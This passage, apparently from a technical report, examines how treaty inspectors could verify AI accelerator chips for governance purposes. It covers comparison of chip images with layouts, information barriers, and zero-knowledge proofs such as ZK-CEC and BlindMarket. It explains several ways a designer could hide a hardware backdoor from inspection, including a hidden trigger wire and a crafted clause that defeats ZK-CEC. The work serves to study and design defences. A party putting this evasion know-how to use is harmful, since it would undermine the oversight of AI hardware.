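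Software can then compare the chip with the layout gate by gate. Designers build most of a chip's logic from standard cells, predesigned gates that each appear many times, and the layout records which cell belongs at each position. The software crops the image of each cell and checks whether it looks like its declared type. To expose the cells, technicians can remove the silicon from the back of the chip while leaving the wiring on the front in place. The metal plugs that join the transistors to the wires then appear as bright dots, in a pattern that differs between most types of cell.

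This shortcut needs pictures of only one layer, but it checks only the gates. A chip with a few wires rerouted between unchanged gates would pass, so inspectors would have to photograph the wiring layers too.

### Red Team vs. Blue Team

The best-known test of cell-by-cell comparison is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany and Belgium. They examined four chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes, for which they had the layouts. They could not alter a finished chip, so one of them, Thorben Moos, changed the layout files instead. The others then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

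Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million, roughly one in 3,000.

The method did much worse on that chip than its overall score suggests. In 24 of the 40 changes, Moos had replaced one standard cell with another. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) list the results for these 24 changes and compare them with the results of a new method they ran on the same pictures.

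| Process | Changes found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Changes found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method reduces each cell to the positions of its bright dots. It builds a model of each cell type from 50 examples, so that dust and noise in single pictures average out. It then checks whether another type fits a given cell better than the declared type. On the 65-nanometre chip, bright blemishes in the pictures looked like extra dots and caused thousands of false alarms.

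Six changes per chip is a small test, because a method that missed a third of such changes would still find all six about 9 per cent of the time. The 2023 team searched blind, while Dorschel and colleagues used published data for which the answers were already known.

The 2023 team needed several thousand pictures, and on the smallest chip a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. Steffen Becker, one of the team's leaders, said a clean room and microscopes designed for chips would improve the detection rate. On a laptop, the analysis took Dorschel and colleagues a little over a day for the 28-nanometre chip, including two to four hours of human review, and about five hours for the 90-nanometre one. Preparing and photographing the samples takes much longer, and can take weeks to months for a complete netlist, according to *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026).

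### Cells that look the same

Better microscopes would not remove every miss, because some cells that do different things look almost or exactly alike in these pictures. Dorschel and colleagues found such pairs in all four libraries. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs with identical dot patterns. Its cells were also more alike overall, and the researchers expect cells to look even more alike on finer processes. Working only in design files, they showed that swapping a few such cells could disable a security check in a small processor.

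The proposed remedy is for designers to tell their software not to use the look-alike cells. Excluding nine cell types from the 28-nanometre processor increased its area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. A treaty could require this for the governance feature and everything that can start work on the cores. A cheat could still put a banned cell into the silicon, but it would look different from the cell it replaced, so the comparison could reveal the swap.

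That protects against someone who swaps cells from the normal library. Dorschel and colleagues exclude attacks in which the foundry changes the manufacturing process, for instance the impurities that make silicon conduct, because such changes may leave no visible trace. They write that no practical defence exists against an attacker without limits. This gap matters most where one government could direct both the designer and the foundry. An independent foundry would print the layout it received, and comparing its commitment with the designer's would reveal any difference between their files.

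### How far this is from a 2026 accelerator

Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, is made with TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes, about five generations after 28 nanometres, and accelerators sold in 2026 use processes at least as fine. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. Forty of the papers on physical chips gave a process size, mostly between 180 and 28 nanometres. Only four dealt with FinFETs, the upright transistors that chipmakers introduced around 2012, and none with the gate-all-around transistors that followed in about 2022. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues could reproduce the main results of only seven of the 187 papers, so even the published accuracy figures may be unreliable.

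Laboratories that work for industry and governments are probably ahead of published research. Kovac (2023), of the German research organisation Fraunhofer, described methods used at a laboratory certified for high-security work to strip chips made on processes down to 7 nanometres. He said that keeping layers even across several millimetres was a challenge, and an H100 is nearly 30 millimetres on a side. The talk's summary includes no figures for how accurately anyone could match such a chip to its layout. According to Lippmann, Baehr and colleagues (2025), a German project called RESEC aimed to develop a complete process for chips of 40 nanometres and below.

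Errors also occur in reading the wiring layers. Gehrmann and colleagues trained an image-recognition model to trace wires on 14 chips, made on processes from about 200 down to 20 nanometres. The model broke, merged, missed or invented 0.62 per cent of the wires when it had trained on other pictures of the same chips, and 5.53 per cent on chips it had never seen. The best earlier method they could reproduce had an error rate of 22.25 per cent on unfamiliar chips. Even at 0.62 per cent, a model would make about 620 mistakes on a tile with 100,000 wires. A laboratory with the layout could correct many of them because it knows where each wire should run, but software that relies too heavily on the layout may miss places where the chip differs from it.

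### Using more chips and microscopes

At the speed assumed earlier for a teardown, one microscope would need about nine days to photograph each wiring layer, or two and a half years for a chip with 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to work in parallel. Inspectors could strip 100 copies of a chip, each to a different layer, and photograph them simultaneously. They could photograph the same layer on several copies, which they need to do anyway to remove noise. They could also divide each layer among many electron beams. Machines that draw chip masks already use 260,000 beams each, although these beams write patterns rather than photograph them.

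With 100 copies of the chip and 100 microscopes, imaging the wiring would take nine days. The transistor layers need finer images, so that work would have to be split among more microscopes. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the equipment and the destroyed chips would be expensive.

However, if inspectors strip each of 100 chips to a different layer and photograph it, they don't get a complete set of pictures of any one chip. Suppose the inspected party has altered one layer in a tenth of its chips. Only one of the photographed chips would show that layer, and it has a 10 per cent chance of being an altered chip. If inspectors photographed every layer of all 100 chips, they would almost certainly catch the change. Photographing one layer per chip is therefore much better at catching a change to the whole production run than a change to a few chips.

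Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also scan only certain components, such as the security module. The 484 tiles that contain the secure processor and its border cover less than 5 square millimetres, and one microscope could photograph a transistor layer there in under a day. These images would show whether the governance feature matches its design, but not whether a second route to the cores runs through the other 99 per cent of the chip.

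### From layout to netlist

Once inspectors know that the chip matches the layout, they still have to check that the layout matches the declared netlist. They can do this without photographs because the layout is an exact file. A transistor forms wherever a gate shape crosses an area of conducting silicon. Shapes that touch on the same layer make one wire, and vertical plugs join wires on neighbouring layers. Extraction software lists the transistors and connections, recognises the patterns that make up each logic gate, and compares the result with the netlist. Designers routinely run this check on their own chips before manufacture, so it works on full-size chips.

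Extraction software recognises only the structures described in its rules, which the foundry supplies and keeps confidential. Inspectors would want extra rules to detect the analog additions that worry Baker and colleagues, such as a rule that flags any capacitor that isn't part of a declared cell.

Extraction needs only the layout and the netlist, and its result can be a single "match" or "no match". Re-running the design software would require the hardware description. Because the software may not produce the same layout twice, the inspectors might also have to show that two different circuits do the same thing.

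### An information barrier for chip images

The comparison could run inside an information barrier like those for warheads. Suppose inspectors choose an accelerator at random from a data centre.

1. Both sides seal the chip and take it to a laboratory. The host's technicians strip it while the inspectors watch.
2. The microscope computes a hash of each picture as it is taken, and both sides keep a copy, so nobody can edit the pictures later.
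3. The host loads the layout tiles and their random values into a computer in a shielded room. The computer rebuilds the hash tree and stops if the root differs from the one the designer deposited before manufacture.
4. From the layout, the computer works out what the microscope should have seen, and counts the tiles where the picture differs.
5. If the count is within a limit fixed in advance, a green light comes on, and otherwise a red one. The computer then erases its memory.

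Nobody is publicly known to have built such a barrier. Its parts exist separately, on older chips and with the layout visible. Baker and colleagues also suggest limiting the output of confidential checks on AI workloads to a few bits.

A barrier for chips may have less to hide than a barrier for warheads. If the accelerator is on sale, photographs of it reveal nothing that a rival could not get from a teardown, so the inspectors could operate the microscope themselves and keep the pictures, and only the layout would have to stay hidden. But the inspectors could then forge pictures. They might move the edge of a wire slightly and learn from the light whether the layout had it in the new place. The host should therefore accept only pictures whose hashes both sides recorded at the microscope.

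### What the lights give away

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. After 40 answers, the inspectors have seen one of 2⁴⁰ possible sequences, so they have learned at most 40 bits, whichever questions they chose. An expected answer carries less. If honest chips get a green light 99 per cent of the time, each verdict on an honest chip reveals about 0.08 bits on average.

Limiting how many bits inspectors learn doesn't limit how valuable those bits are. If inspectors could adjust their questions as in the plutonium example, 40 answers could expose four dimensions of the foundry's process. The treaty should therefore cap the number of verdicts over the life of a design, as well as fixing the question and the tolerances in advance.

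More detailed answers can reveal more about the design. Pass and fail lights give at most 1 bit per answer, and adding a third light for "inconclusive" raises that to about 1.6. Naming one failed tile out of 80,000 gives about 16 bits, and a separate verdict on every tile could give up to 80,000. The time taken can also leak information, because a computer may work longer on a dense tile than on an empty one, so the light should come on at a preset time.

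### Honest chips that fail

Suppose the computer wrongly flags one honest tile in 10,000. On an honest chip with 80,000 tiles, it would flag about 8, and only one honest chip in 3,000 would have no flagged tiles. If any flagged tile triggered a red light, almost every honest chip would fail the inspection.

Allowing up to 16 flagged tiles would pass more than 99 per cent of unaltered chips. It would also pass a chip with the wire *d* and its comparison circuit in one tile, because one extra flag would be indistinguishable from the false ones. A limit on the number of flagged tiles can catch only widespread changes.

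The obvious way to resolve a flagged tile is to open it, which reveals that part of the layout to the inspector. Eight tiles are only 0.01% of the chip, but the amount revealed grows with every inspection. An inspector could also force the host to open a particular tile by getting dust onto that part of the sample.

Examining the same tiles on another chip would reveal less. Dust falls at random, so the chance that any tile gives a false alarm on both chips is less than one in 1,000. A change in the masks would appear on both. The barrier could therefore light red only if the same tile fails on both chips, and the host would have to open a tile only then. This doesn't help with recurring errors, such as cells that the software always confuses, and it would miss a change made to only one chip.

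All this assumes a far lower error rate than anyone has published. If a standard cell has ten transistors on average, an accelerator with 80 billion transistors has about 8 billion cells. At the 2023 rate of one false alarm in 3,000 cells, the computer would wrongly flag 2.7 million cells, or more than 30 in every tile. To wrongly flag only one tile in 10,000, it would need an error rate of about one in a billion cells. Human reviewers in the 2023 study could look at 500 suspicious cells and dismiss them, but behind an information barrier nobody is allowed to look at the flagged cells.

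### A computer that both sides trust

The computer in the shielded room stores the layout and computes the verdict, so the inspectors must authenticate it and the host must certify it, as with a warhead detector. Images of 100 layers at the resolution assumed earlier would take up about 800 terabytes, so the barrier would need modern processors, perhaps the same kind of chip that is under inspection.

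Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors using their own equipment could run the same calculation on devices from different suppliers, which would expose a backdoor unless the suppliers had coordinated. The barrier could work similarly, with one computer from each side checking the same pictures against the same layout, and a verdict would count only if they agreed. Both computers would stay with the host afterwards, and the problem of who handles a device last would remain.

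Inspectors could use Moos's trick to keep testing the computer during the comparisons. Before some of them, the inspectors could have the barrier change a few randomly chosen cells in its copy of the layout, after it had checked the hash tree. The light should then turn red. Since the inspectors already know the correct answer, they learn almost nothing about the chip, and a computer rigged always to show green would fail the first such test. The test would not catch a computer that ignored one particular change, such as a change to the circuit that produces *d*.

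### When the evidence has been destroyed

If the light turns red, the host may say that the laboratory damaged the sample, and nobody can check the chip again because the analysis destroyed it. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, the published notes of a blockchain-industry workshop, discusses this problem for secure processors. It suggests stopping the analysis halfway and keeping what remains as evidence, or stripping the chip in public, like a recount of votes. It also suggests mixing deliberately altered chips into the sample and committing to a list of them, to catch examiners who don't look carefully.

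The participants did not arrive at a protocol, and they could not say what should happen if an examiner passed a chip on the list or accused one that was not. They noted that a half-destroyed chip may no longer be able to prove its identity with its secret keys. For treaty inspectors, a serial mark on the silicon and an unbroken chain of seals from the data centre would be simpler than cryptography.

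The signed pictures would remain after the chip was destroyed, so both sides could repeat the calculation on another computer. They could not repeat the polishing, and any scratch in the sample would also appear in the pictures. The laboratory could reduce this risk by comparing each layer before removing it and stopping at the first unexplained difference.

If both sides kept several chips from each wafer under joint seal, they could resolve a disputed result by repeating the comparison on another chip of the same model from the same wafer, perhaps at a laboratory the host chose. A foundry prints all chips of the same model on a wafer from the same masks, so an altered mask changes all of them. A repeat would not settle a dispute about a chip that someone had rewired individually after manufacture. For those cases, the treaty would need a rule on which side gets the benefit of the doubt,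 agreed before any chip fails the comparison.

### What a reference chip can show

Inspectors could avoid using the layout by comparing chips with each other. Researchers often assume they have a "golden" chip, one they know to be genuine, and compare its layers with those of a suspect chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes this method. The comparison needs no secret file, and for a chip model on sale it needs no barrier either. It should also produce fewer false alarms, because two chips made from the same masks share the small distortions that make manufactured chips differ from their layout.

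Inspectors could compare chips without destroying them by measuring power use and other signals, but less precisely. According to the 2015 paper, this typically detects a malicious circuit only if it is no more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the original design. On an H100, that means a circuit of at least 8 million transistors. The circuit that produces *d* needs only a few hundred, so these measurements would probably miss it.

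Inspectors could spend a year comparing a few samples of one chip model with the committed layout, then use those samples as references for checking later deliveries. As with a warhead template, the value of a match depends on how reliable the reference is.

| Comparison | What a match shows | What a cheat could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Chip with reference chip | Both came from the same design, as far as the pictures show | A bypass present in both |
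| Chip with committed layout | The foundry made what the designer declared, as far as the pictures show | A bypass in the declared layout |
| Layout with netlist | The drawing contains the declared gates and connections | A bypass in the declared netlist |

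## Zero-knowledge proofs about a hidden circuit

Even if an accelerator, its layout and its netlist all match, somebody still has to check the netlist's logic for a bypass such as *d*. A laboratory can do this if both sides trust its staff, or an information barrier can if both sides trust the same computer.

In a zero-knowledge proof, the designer and the inspectors each run a program on their own computer, and the two programs exchange messages. If the proof succeeds, the inspectors know that the circuit the designer committed to obeys a published rule, and they learn little else about it.

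The closest working example is ZK-CEC, which Shen and colleagues built for vendors who sell circuit blocks. It is an equivalence check that lets a vendor prove its secret circuit gives the same outputs as a public specification for every input. The specification can be a table of inputs and outputs, or an unoptimised version of the circuit. The vendor can publish it and still have something to sell, because finding a smaller circuit for a known function is hard. Researchers keep publishing better circuits for the AES S-box, a small part of a standard encryption method whose function is public. Under a treaty, the specification could be the public design of the secure processor, and the secret circuit could be the version the designer tuned for its own chip.

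### Joining the two circuits

The designer connects both circuits to the same inputs and compares each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. An OR gate combines the comparisons into a single output, *z*. Engineers call the combined circuit a miter. If no input makes *z* equal 1, the two circuits are equivalent.

In the running example, let *r* stand for *request* and *a* for *approve*. The specification outputs *s* = *r* AND *a*, and the hidden circuit outputs *h*. If *h* is actually *r* AND (*a* OR *d*), where *d* is 1 when the register holds the secret value, then *s* is 0 and *h* is 1 when *r* = 1, *a* = 0 and *d* = 1. Testers would need centuries to find that input by trial, but an equivalence check fails if the two outputs differ on even one input.

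The designer then translates the miter into a logic formula, a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins a few conditions with OR. The specification's AND gate becomes three clauses:

(*r* OR NOT *s*), (*a* OR NOT *s*), (NOT *r* OR NOT *a* OR *s*)

An honest hidden circuit gives the same three clauses with *h* in place of *s*. Requiring *z* to be 1 adds (*s* OR *h*) and (NOT *s* OR NOT *h*). If some input made the outputs differ, the resulting values would make all eight clauses true. The designer therefore has to show that no set of values does this.

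It does so by resolution. Each step combines a clause that contains a variable with one that contains its negation, dropping that variable and joining what is left. Combining (*s* OR *h*) with (*r* OR NOT *s*) gives (*r* OR *h*), and combining this with (*r* OR NOT *h*) leaves only *r*. Two similar steps give *a*. Since *r* and *a* must both be 1, four more steps derive *s* and *h*, and another two reach a contradiction with (NOT *s* OR NOT *h*). These ten steps prove that the circuits are equivalent. If the hidden circuit contained *d*, no such proof could exist, because the secret register value would make every clause true.

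### Checking the steps without seeing them

The designer has to convince the inspectors that every step is valid while hiding the clauses. ZK-CEC gives each variable and each negated variable its own number, and turns a clause into a polynomial that equals zero at the numbers of its members. If the letters also stand for the numbers, (*s* OR *h*) becomes (*x* − *s*)(*x* − *h*). Write *s′* for the number of NOT *s*. The first step above is valid because of two identities:

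(*x* − *r*) · (*x* − *s*)(*x* − *h*) = (*x* − *r*)(*x* − *h*) · (*x* − *s*)

(*x* − *h*) · (*x* − *r*)(*x* − *s′*) = (*x* − *r*)(*x* − *h*) · (*x* − *s′*)

Each left side is an old clause multiplied by a factor the designer supplies, and each right side is the new clause multiplied by the variable that drops out.

The designer commits to the polynomials' coefficients with a different method from the hash deposit. A joint set-up gives the inspectors one secret number, Δ, and a random key *v* for each value *u* that the designer wants to commit. It gives the designer

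*q* = *v* + *u*Δ

The inspectors learn nothing about *u*, because *v* is random. To claim a different value *u*₂ later, the designer would have to produce *v* + *u*₂Δ, which it cannot do without guessing Δ.

Both sides can add these commitments, or multiply them by public numbers, without exchanging messages. The inspectors choose a random point *x* from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, and the two programs evaluate the committed polynomials there. With that many possibilities, different polynomials almost never agree at the chosen point, so a false step would almost certainly fail. Another check confirms that each clause used in a step came from the formula or an earlier step, without revealing which one. Finally, the designer proves that the last clause is empty, which means the formula contradicts itself.

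With this kind of commitment, the proof convinces only the party that holds Δ. Anyone who knew Δ could forge a commitment, so a recording of the session would not persuade another state. Each treaty member would have to run the protocol itself or trust the inspectors.

### Secret formulas that contradict themselves

ZK-CEC extends ZKUNSAT, an earlier protocol for proving that a public formula has no solution. Keeping the formula secret would make it easy for the designer to cheat by inventing a wire *w* and adding the clauses *w* and NOT *w*. The formula would then have no solution whatever the circuit did, and the proof would succeed.

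Shen and colleagues therefore require three checks besides the main proof:

- **The public part is correct.** The designer opens its commitments to the public clauses, and the inspectors compare them with clauses they worked out from the specification.
- **The secret part has a solution by itself.** Any real circuit of this kind passes, because its gates settle on some output for every input. The designer sends disguised numbers for one solution. The inspectors check that no two are opposites, and that every secret clause equals zero at one or more of them.
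- **The two parts share only the circuit's inputs and outputs.** Otherwise the designer could add the clause NOT *z* to the secret formula. That clause has a solution by itself but contradicts the public requirement that *z* be 1. The designer rules this out by committing to the reciprocal of each secret clause's value at every other public number. Only a value other than zero has a reciprocal.

A designer could still hide a backdoor from treaty inspectors despite these checks. Suppose the hidden circuit contains the wire *d*, and the designer adds the single clause NOT *d* to the secret formula. The formula still has solutions, since most register values leave *d* off, and the separation check passes because *d* is internal. No solution now lets the outputs differ, so the designer can prove that a circuit with a backdoor is equivalent to the specification. The checks establish that the secret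 formula has a solution, but not that it describes a complete circuit.

This matters less in the sale Shen and colleagues had in mind, because the vendor opens the commitment when the buyer pays, and the buyer can then spot a clause that belongs to no gate. Treaty inspectors would never receive the whole netlist, so they would need a further proof that every secret clause comes from a gate in the committed netlist, that no two gates drive the same wire, and that every feedback loop passes through a register.

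### What the proof reveals

The inspectors learn how many clauses the proof uses, the width of the longest, and the total number of terms in them. From these they can tell the length of the proof and roughly the number of gates. Shen and colleagues consider this acceptable, and even useful to a vendor who wants to advertise a small circuit. A chipmaker probably wouldn't much mind inspectors learning the size of its licence-checking block.

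A rival with a candidate netlist, perhaps from a teardown, could still use these numbers to test it by running the same solving software and checking whether the resulting proof had the same length. The designer could prevent this by padding the proof with useless steps, though this would take some extra time.

An optional shortcut makes ZK-CEC up to 2.88 times faster. It merges runs of steps whose intermediate results the proof uses only once, so the two programs store and look up fewer clauses. It also reveals the length of each merged run to the inspectors. Shen and colleagues argue that inspectors could not rebuild the proof from these lengths, because the runs could fit together in too many ways. For a 4-bit adder with 90 runs, there are at least 89 factorial possible arrangements, a 137-digit number. This makes it impractical to rebuild the proof blindly, but a rival could still check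 a guess, and the list of run lengths would rule out more wrong guesses than the total alone.

### Results on 37 small circuits

By their count, Shen and colleagues tested 37 circuits, including adders, multipliers, arbiters and parts of encryption methods. They ran the tests on one server with 80 gigabytes of memory for each side.

| Circuit | Clauses in the secret formula | Steps in the proof | Time, seconds | Time with the shortcut, seconds |
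|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter with 4 inputs | 21 | 97 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 8-bit adder | 128 | 1,671 | 4 | 2 |
| 4-bit multiplier | 246 | 16,250 | 53 | 20 |
| 5-bit multiplier | 436 | 100,619 | 424 | 160 |
| 6-bit multiplier | 683 | 667,234 | 4,125 | 1,455 |
| AES S-box | 700 | 236,862 | 4,951 | 1,763 |

Checking the resolution steps took most of the time, so proof length matters more than circuit size. Adding one bit to the multiplier made its proof six or seven times longer. Ordinary solving software takes 0.0082 seconds for the 4-bit multiplier and 0.0636 seconds for the 5-bit one, so even with the shortcut, secrecy makes the process about 2,500 times slower. Runs on larger circuits ran out of memory or time.

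### From an S-box to an accelerator

The S-box has 700 clauses, or roughly 230 gates at three clauses each. An accelerator has about 8 billion gates, some 35 million times as many. If the whole chip could be split into pieces as easy to prove as the S-box, proving them all with the shortcut would take one server nearly 2,000 years, or a thousand servers about two years.

Real pieces would be harder. Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers in AI chips involves multiplying 11-bit values. If each extra bit kept multiplying the time by nine, one 11-bit multiplier would take almost three years, and the memory would run out long before then. But inspectors care about the circuits that check licences and start jobs, which are mostly control logic, and they don't need to know that the multipliers multiply correctly. In the tests, the control logic of a small state machine took only 1.3 seconds.

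Shen and colleagues suggest dividing a large design into modules and proving each one separately, as engineers already do in ordinary verification. The same approach could handle circuits with memory, which ZK-CEC doesn't yet cover. The registers would serve as boundaries, and each proof would cover the logic that computes the next register values from the current ones.

Proving pieces separately requires the hidden circuit to have the same registers as the public design, but engineers often move logic across registers to get a faster clock. The designer must also prove that the pieces connect as the public design requires. Otherwise, it could prove every piece correct but wire them together differently. Inspectors would learn the approximate size of each piece, which would give them a rough map of the block. The designer could run the proofs in parallel, though, and would need to prove a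 repeated block only once if it also proved that the copies were identical.

### Proving a rule instead of an equivalence

An equivalence check requires a full specification, which a designer will not publish for its scheduler. The designer could instead prove that the scheduler obeys a rule, for example that no core starts while *approve* is off. Shen and colleagues describe how to adapt their method to do this. The public part of the formula would describe a violation of the rule, and the designer would prove that no behaviour of the secret circuit matches that description.

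ZSafe, a newer system presented in October 2026 (Liu, Parker and Luo, 2026), proves safety properties of much larger hidden designs, meaning rules that something bad never happens. In tests on 69 adapted benchmarks with up to 300,000 gates, 90 per cent of the proofs finished within an hour, though those for the largest designs may not have been among them. ZSafe also ties the formula to the hardware design it is supposed to describe, which is the link a prover could exploit in ZK-CEC by adding the clause NOT *d*.

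A block of 300,000 gates is still tiny compared with an accelerator, with less than 1 per cent of the gates in a secure processor that takes up half a per cent of the chip. But it is far larger than each of the scattered security blocks that Ansari describes. If a designer kept the circuits that start jobs small and separate, ZSafe might be able to handle them.

Some rules concern what must eventually happen, for example that *approve* must go off after a licence expires. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe et al., 2026) shows how to prove such rules about a committed system. The designer publishes a certificate that assigns a number to each state of the system. The number must never rise, and it must fall every time the forbidden event occurs, which in this example is another clock tick with *approve* still on after the licence has expired. Since the number can't fall below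 zero, the event can happen only a limited number of times.

Within two hours, one version of this method handled systems with about 4,000 states and another handled about two million, far fewer than the 2⁶⁴ states of a single 64-bit register. The computation the second version needs doesn't depend directly on the number of states, but the designer has to describe the system as a set of simple arithmetic rules instead of gates. The certificate is public, so it could leak a designer's secrets even if the proof leaked nothing. Berrang and colleagues warn that in the extreme case it could reveal the whole system, and they leave the choice of a safe certificate as an open problem.

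### Running tests on a hidden circuit

Earlier systems for hidden circuits use simulation, which takes less work to set up but cannot rule out a rare trigger. *Pythia*, by Mouris and Tsoutsos, lets a vendor prove how a circuit responds to test inputs without disclosing its netlist. According to Shen and colleagues, the vendor feeds the netlist as a secret input to a virtual machine that produces zero-knowledge proofs of what it computes. The buyer supplies the test inputs and receives the outputs, with proof that the hidden circuit produced them. Inspectors could therefore trust that the test results were not invented, but they would still have to guess the 64-bit value that switches on *d*, so they would almost certainly miss the backdoor.

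*zk-Sherlock* (Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos, 2022) looks for the trigger itself by counting how often each wire switches during the tests, because the trigger of a hidden circuit normally doesn't switch. The wire *d* would never switch, so inspectors could become suspicious of it without finding the secret value. But honest chips also have wires that rarely switch, such as error alarms, and a threshold strict enough to flag *d* might flag those too. The designer would then have to explain each one, perhaps by revealing the circuit around it, which could bring back the argument over disclosure.

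A secure processor's power use can reveal its keys if the number of wires that switch depends on the data. *ZK-Audit* (Rieyan and Tsoutsos, 2026) estimates this dependence from a netlist. An AES S-box exceeded the paper's limit in 86 of 100 trials. The paper also specifies a zero-knowledge proof that would let a client verify the switching count without seeing the netlist. The method covers only the sampled inputs and leaves out physical effects in the finished chip.

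Another option is joint computation, in which two parties calculate something from both their secrets and see only the answer. *MPℓ◦C*, by Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos, tests hidden circuits by combining joint computation with logic locking, which makes a circuit work only with the right key. Liu and colleagues note that the tests of Pythia and MPℓ◦C relied mainly on a set of benchmark circuits from 1985.

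### Joint checking in BlindMarket

BlindMarket lets a vendor and a buyer formally verify a circuit through joint computation. The vendor writes the circuit's behaviour over a fixed number of clock cycles as a formula, stores the formula as tables of 0s and 1s, and masks them with random bits. The buyer takes one design from the vendor's catalogue by oblivious transfer, a protocol that hides the buyer's choice from the vendor and the other designs from the buyer. The vendor's and buyer's computers then remove the mask inside the joint computation and search for a case that breaks the buyer's rule. Both sides learn whether such a case exists, but neither sees the other's input.

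Inspectors with intelligence about a particular trigger could check for it without telling the designer what they knew, whereas in ZK-CEC and ZSafe the rule is public.

Secrecy makes the search very slow because every step has to process the whole formula. Liu and colleagues add two shortcuts. Before the transfer, the vendor can prune the circuit by deleting logic that cannot affect the signals in the buyer's rule. The solver also tries the circuit's control signals first, since setting one of them often makes much of the remaining logic irrelevant. The table gives some of their running times with the second shortcut.

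| Design | Clock ticks covered | Whole design | Pruned design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small state machine | 3 | 98 seconds | 66 seconds |
| Round-robin arbiter | 6 | 302 seconds | 289 seconds |
| Memory controller | 1 | 37 days | 294 seconds |
| Bus arbiter | 1 | Timed out | 474 seconds |
| Debug controller | 4 | 4.1 days | 4.0 days |

With both shortcuts, all 13 designs in the results finished, taking from about a minute to four days. Pruning helped the memory controller greatly because only a small part of it affected the rule, but it did almost nothing for the debug controller. Secrecy slowed the search by factors ranging from about 3,000 for a pruned state machine to 84,000 for the whole memory controller.

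The checks cover only one to seven clock cycles. If a check begins from the chip's start-up state, a backdoor that takes longer to arm would go undetected.

The larger obstacle for inspectors is that BlindMarket assumes both sides follow the protocol. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious party could affect the result by supplying a malformed input, and they leave protection against this to other work. A cheating designer could feed in a formula without *d*, or delete *d* during pruning, which the designer carries out alone. BlindMarket would then give a correct result for the wrong circuit. To prevent this, the designer would have to prove that its input came from the committed netlist and that pruning removed only irrelevant logic. This would add the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof to that of the joint computation.

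### Choosing what to prove about the example

A proof covers only the statement the two sides agreed on. If the designer proves that its secure processor is equivalent to the public design, the inspectors know that the committed block checks licences correctly, but the *approve* wire may still lead nowhere. If the designer also proves that the scheduler's output equals *request* AND *approve*, that second proof rules out *d* at that gate. A factory test connection that feeds the cores directly would lie outside the circuit being compared, so the proof would still succeed.

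To rule out a bypass, the statement being proved has to cover every way of starting the cores. The inspectors and the designer would agree on names for the wires that start the cores. The designer would prove that, in the committed netlist, no core begins work without approval and the list of starting wires is complete. Proving completeness involves the whole chip, although the proof can hide the gates.

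A proof about the chip's wiring might take less computation than one about its logic. The designer would secretly mark each gate as being on the host's side or the cores' side, then prove that no wire crosses from the host's side to the cores' side except at a gate that *approve* controls. The work would grow roughly in proportion to the number of wires, whereas a resolution proof can grow exponentially. The rule would be too strict for a chip whose cores read data directly from memory that the host can write to, so the designer would have to separate the wires that start jobs from those that carry data. ZK-CEC does not include a protocol for this, so somebody would have to develop one.

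The proof must also be about the right netlist. The inspectors hold a hash that the designer deposited before manufacture, while ZK-CEC creates new commitments during the session. The designer would have to prove that the hash and the commitments refer to the same circuit, which would take less computation with a hash function such as Poseidon. Even then, the proof would cover only the committed netlist, so inspectors would still have to compare the chip, layout and netlist.

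A designer's failure to produce a proof is weak evidence of cheating, because the proving software may run out of memory even on a compliant circuit. An honest designer can reduce this risk by trying the proof privately before depositing the commitment and, while it can still change the chip, simplifying any circuit that takes too long to prove.
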